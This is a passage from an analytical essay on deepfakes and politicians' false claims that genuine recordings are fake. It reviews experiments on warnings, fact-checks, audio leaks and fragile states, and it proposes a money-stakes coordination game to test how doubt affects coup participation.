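The short versions deceived no more people than the full one, but they left more people unsure. People who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale. The short clips made only about 8.5 more people in every 100 unsure, so the average loss of trust through uncertainty was tiny, about 0.015 points. The finding is still often cited as evidence that deepfakes erode trust.

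Even that figure needs to be read with care. The researchers randomized only which video people saw, so those who became unsure may differ from the others in ways that also affect trust. No group watched an unrelated video, so the explanation may have reduced uncertainty more than the short clips increased it. Some people may also have said they did not know because nobody can know what Obama has said in private.

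Political loyalty can also make people doubt a genuine recording. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that researchers ran two experiments with a sample of 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. According to *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), participants often mistook an authentic video for a deepfake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. A politician whose supporters already suspect a forgery may therefore not have to deny the recording.

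### Warnings can make people wrongly sure

Governments and newsrooms often respond to deepfakes by warning the public about them. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested one such warning in two American experiments in 2020. The warning, shown above a video, said computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which could make people appear to say things they had never said. It did not say the video was fake.

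The first experiment, with 1,396 people, used an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake version. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between the two increases was not significant, so the warning made people more suspicious without helping them tell real from fake.

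In the second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which he promised to protect abortion rights. They then said whether they agreed that the clip was a deepfake.

| Response to "this is a deepfake" | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 29.9% | 24.8% |
| Neither agreed nor disagreed | 45.9% | 40.6% |
| Agreed | 24.2% | 34.6% |

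The warning left fewer people undecided and led more people to wrongly call the clip fake. It also caused a 14.1 percentage point drop in the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

Because the warning appeared directly above the video, some people may have thought it referred to that video. A news report about deepfakes heard a month earlier might have a weaker effect, and months of alarming coverage a stronger one. Ternovski and colleagues also caution that their result does not apply to every way of informing people about deepfakes.

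Other methods may do better. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot AI-made video and audio of politicians. In authenticity disputes, such training helps only if people also continue to accept genuine recordings. Labels on individual items are more precise than general warnings. In two American experiments with 7,579 participants in total, every label tested reduced belief in misleading AI-generated images. But in an unresolved dispute, nobody knows whether the recording needs a label.

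In another American experiment, an article that stressed the dangers of disinformation increased support for heavily restrictive regulation, while a balanced article did not. A government that wants to censor its critics could therefore benefit from alarm about deepfakes even if it never calls a particular recording fake.

### Fact-checks of false denials

In April 2021 Schiff and colleagues also tested whether a fact-check could cancel the effect of a denial. Some participants read the denial that invoked uncertainty, then a statement in which an unnamed non-partisan organisation said it had found evidence that the politician did make the comments.

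The denial alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations compared with silence. Adding the fact-check eliminated this gain, leaving a difference of -0.01. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the denial's effect was only borderline significant in this experiment, which left little for the fact-check to remove, and the test covered only text.

It also tested the fact-checkers under favorable conditions. Participants saw their statement immediately, nobody disputed it afterwards, and participants had no reason to think the fact-checkers belonged to a faction. In Iraq, by contrast, Nouri al-Maliki repeated his claim of forgery after Tech 4 Peace rejected it. Many people also never see a fact-check, and few look for one. In the American experiment, fewer than 2% of participants clicked on the links about spotting fake news and deepfakes that they received at the end.

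Fact-checks can also help politicians targeted by fakes. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) ran an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos damaged the politician's reputation and reduced participants' stated intention to vote for the politician, whether or not the videos were made with AI. Text-only fakes did not have these effects. Journalistic fact-checks reduced the harm from the videos.

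Dan's result supports part of the forgery explanation, since fabricated video changed what people thought of its target. It also supports the view that cheapfakes can be as harmful as deepfakes. But a forgery can do harm without convincing people. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, participants rated a deepfake and a cheapfake low on credibility, but both left them with a false belief, and the deepfake made them think worse of the politician. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a similar result from a 2021 experiment with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, where deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realised they were fake.

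Proving that a recording is false may therefore leave some of the harm in place, which is a problem for any plan that relies on a quick forensic finding to calm people. A survey that measures only whether people believe a forgery could also underestimate its effect.

### The missing countries and the missing audio

No known experiment tests how people in a fragile state react when a politician dismisses a genuine recording as fake. Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, describe a broader gap in knowledge of how people in the Global South perceive and respond to deepfakes.

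The nearest evidence comes from simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, cited by Schiff and colleagues, which found that fact-checking works against misinformation. Of these countries, Nigeria comes closest to a fragile state, so weak institutions do not necessarily make people ignore corrections. But the experiments tested corrections of false stories, not whether people can be persuaded that a genuine recording is real after its subject has called it fake.

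In a study of 8,070 people in countries including Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and China, those who had already seen a deepfake of the American celebrity Kim Kardashian were more likely to believe its claim when they saw it again. Repeated exposure may therefore make forgeries that circulate for weeks more convincing, though people who had already seen the video may also have differed from the others in their online habits.

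American results could overstate or understate how well denials work elsewhere. In a country where people distrust the press more than Americans do, they might believe a politician's denial more readily. But people who expect officials to lie might ignore it. Experiments in stable democracies can't determine which effect is stronger.

The lack of experiments on denials of audio is just as serious, because the disputed leaks attributed to Maliki, Ardol and Manipur's former chief minister were all audio. Schiff and colleagues leave open how well a denial works against sound alone. They cite an earlier finding that people rated fake audio slightly more credible than deepfake video, but the difference was not significant. A leaked call lacks the visual detail that may have made video hard to deny, and the speaker can claim that someone impersonated them. Denials may therefore work better against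 audio, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### From a survey answer to a mutiny

A survey respondent who says they would still support a politician risks nothing, unlike an officer who joins a coup. The American experiments also asked people for their own opinions, but not what they thought others would believe or do.

These results cannot be translated directly into a risk of unrest. Suppose 1,000 students hear that an official ordered a killing, and those who believe it will march only if they expect at least 400 to join. If 44% believe it and all know this, they march. A denial that reduces the share to 36% stops the march. If the students needed only 300 people, the march would still go ahead after the denial, with 360 students instead of 440. If they needed 500, they would not have marched even without the denial.

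The average person's reaction may also be the wrong thing to measure. A denial that calms most voters could still enrage the few hundred people most likely to riot. Ordinary voters' answers also do not show how the few commanders who matter in a coup would react.

The scandals were different too, involving offensive remarks by politicians who had left office, and the denial followed immediately. People who have lost relatives in a massacre might react very differently when a minister calls the footage fake. None of the denial experiments used a proof-of-life video, so they do not test the kind of doubt that is most dangerous to a ruler in the coordination model.

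### An experiment with something at stake

Researchers could imitate these decisions more closely with a game played for money. They might recruit adults in a country with weak courts and tell them about a fictional organisation whose chairman may be too ill to lead. In groups of five, each player would decide whether to join an attempt to replace the chairman. Joining a successful attempt would earn a bonus, joining a failed one would cost twice that amount, and staying out would leave a player's earnings unchanged. An attempt would need at least three players and would be more likely to succeed if the chairman was ill.

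Before deciding, players would watch a speech by an actor playing the chairman. The researchers would vary four things at random:

- whether the actor looks healthy or has obvious symptoms
- whether players see comments suggesting that the video is AI-made
- whether players learn that everyone in their group saw the same material
- whether an examiner confirms that the video is genuine before they decide

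The researchers could tell all players at the start that some videos in the game were synthetic, so players would have a true reason for doubt. They would ask each player whether he or she thought the video was real, with "unsure" as a possible answer, and what he or she expected the others to do.

If doubt drives action, the comments should make more players join even when the chairman looks healthy, and the examiner's confirmation should bring the number back down. The coordination model also predicts a larger effect when players know that the others saw the comments. If the content of the video matters more, symptoms should lead players to join with or without the comments, and confirmation should not stop them. The soldiers' statement in Gabon does not separate these two explanations, but this experiment would. A further version could use a forged clip of the chairman collapsing to test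 how players act when they believe a fake.

The researchers would need about 580 players in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in joining from 44% to 36%. They would need about 4,700 players in total to detect whether shared knowledge changes the effect of the comments by 8 percentage points. They could have players decide alone and group them afterwards, so that one player's choice did not influence another's.

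Retired officers would be especially useful participants because they have worked in military hierarchies. Serving soldiers would be even more relevant, but in some countries even a hypothetical question about replacing a leader could endanger them. Losing a day's pay is also a poor substitute for the fear of prison or death, so the game would be better at showing how doubt changes people's expectations of each other than at predicting how many would rebel.
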